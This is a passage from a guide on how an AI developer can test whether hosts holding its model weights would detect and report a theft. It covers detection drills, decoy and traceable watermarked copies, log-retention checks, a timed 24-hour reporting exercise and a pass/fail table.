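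A few successful drills are only weak evidence that staff would notice a real theft. If staff notice three drills out of three, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above 37%. Ten out of ten raises that lower bound to 74%. Staff are also more alert than usual just after a drill, so later drills should be months apart.

### Marked copies

A marked copy can reveal a theft between drills, which each test the host on only one day. One type of marked copy is a decoy, a file that looks like weights but that nobody has any reason to open. Even one read is suspicious, so the host can set an alert for any read and get few false alarms. The host has to turn on the data-access log for the decoy and exclude its own scanners and backup software from the alert.

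Decoys work best against a thief who looks around or copies everything. A thief who picks one file at random from four real copies and one decoy has only a 20% chance of picking the decoy. An insider who knows which copies are real will avoid the decoy, so very few people should know where the decoys are. The main register should not label them as decoys either, since a thief might read it. An auditor can identify them from a separate sealed list.

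The other type is a traceable copy, which contains the real model with small changes that differ for each host. If the weights turn up on a public site, the developer can check them against its records to see which host had that version. Ten places that can each take one of two values are enough to distinguish 1,024 hosts. The developer would repeat the pattern many times through the model, because conversion to lower precision or further training could erase some of it. The developer should test whether the pattern survives both, and whether the model still performs as well as it did without the changes.

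Caches and snapshots inherit the mark, so a traceable copy can identify the host but not which of the 142 places the thief copied from. The mark is also useless until the developer obtains the stolen files. Mistral's watermark could have been useful because somebody published the model, but if a thief keeps the weights private, only the decoy offers an early warning.

### Checking how long the logs last

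Many thefts are discovered months late, so the host must also be able to investigate past events. The auditor picks a past drill and asks the host to produce every record of it within a day, including those that show who made the copy, when, from which address and how much data left. A host that has run no drills can use a routine event with a known date, such as the delivery of a model.

One successful search doesn't rule out gaps in the log. A simple check is to have a program read a small marker file once a day, then count the log entries for those reads. There should be 365 after a year. If there are 340, the host has lost some records, and the missing dates may show why. The auditor should also ask who can delete the log.

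Imperva's ten-month delay in discovering a theft suggests keeping records for at least a year, and keeping data-access logs longer for accounts that hold only weights. Those accounts should have few reads, so their logs are cheap to store.

### A timed exercise for the host

The last test measures how long the host's on-call staff take to notify the developer. Without warning, the exercise leader gives them a realistic alert about a copy of the weights. The staff have to work out that the disk held weights, find the developer's emergency contact and report what they know. The contact should not know the date of the exercise, because it also tests the developer's response.

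Hosts will be tempted to wait until they are sure before reporting. At LastPass, confirmation came 118 days after the copying began, which would be far too late for a developer. The contract should therefore count the 24 hours from when the host has a reasonable suspicion, and the exercise should use incomplete evidence. A useful first report can be short, covering which copy is involved, when the suspicious activity began, whether it has stopped, and whether the key may also be exposed.

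| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | Staff stop the transfer before it ends, or report it within the agreed time, and can say which file left | Nobody reacts, or someone closes the alert as normal activity |
| Decoy | One read sends an alert to the host and the developer within minutes | The read leaves no record, or the alert goes to an unread mailbox |
| Traceable copy | The developer identifies the right host from a converted or retrained test version | Conversion erases the mark, or two hosts have the same one |
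| Log check | The host produces complete records of an old event within a day | Records are missing, or show that someone shared the copy but not who read it |
| Timed exercise | A named person at the developer gets a usable report within 24 hours | The host waits for certainty, calls the wrong company or doesn't realise that the disk held weights |

The developer should run the tests in this order because each result helps in planning the next test. If a drill leaves no log entry, there is no point in testing how fast people respond to one. A host that fails only the timed exercise is the easiest to fix, since it mainly needs an up-to-date phone number and permission for the night shift to call it.
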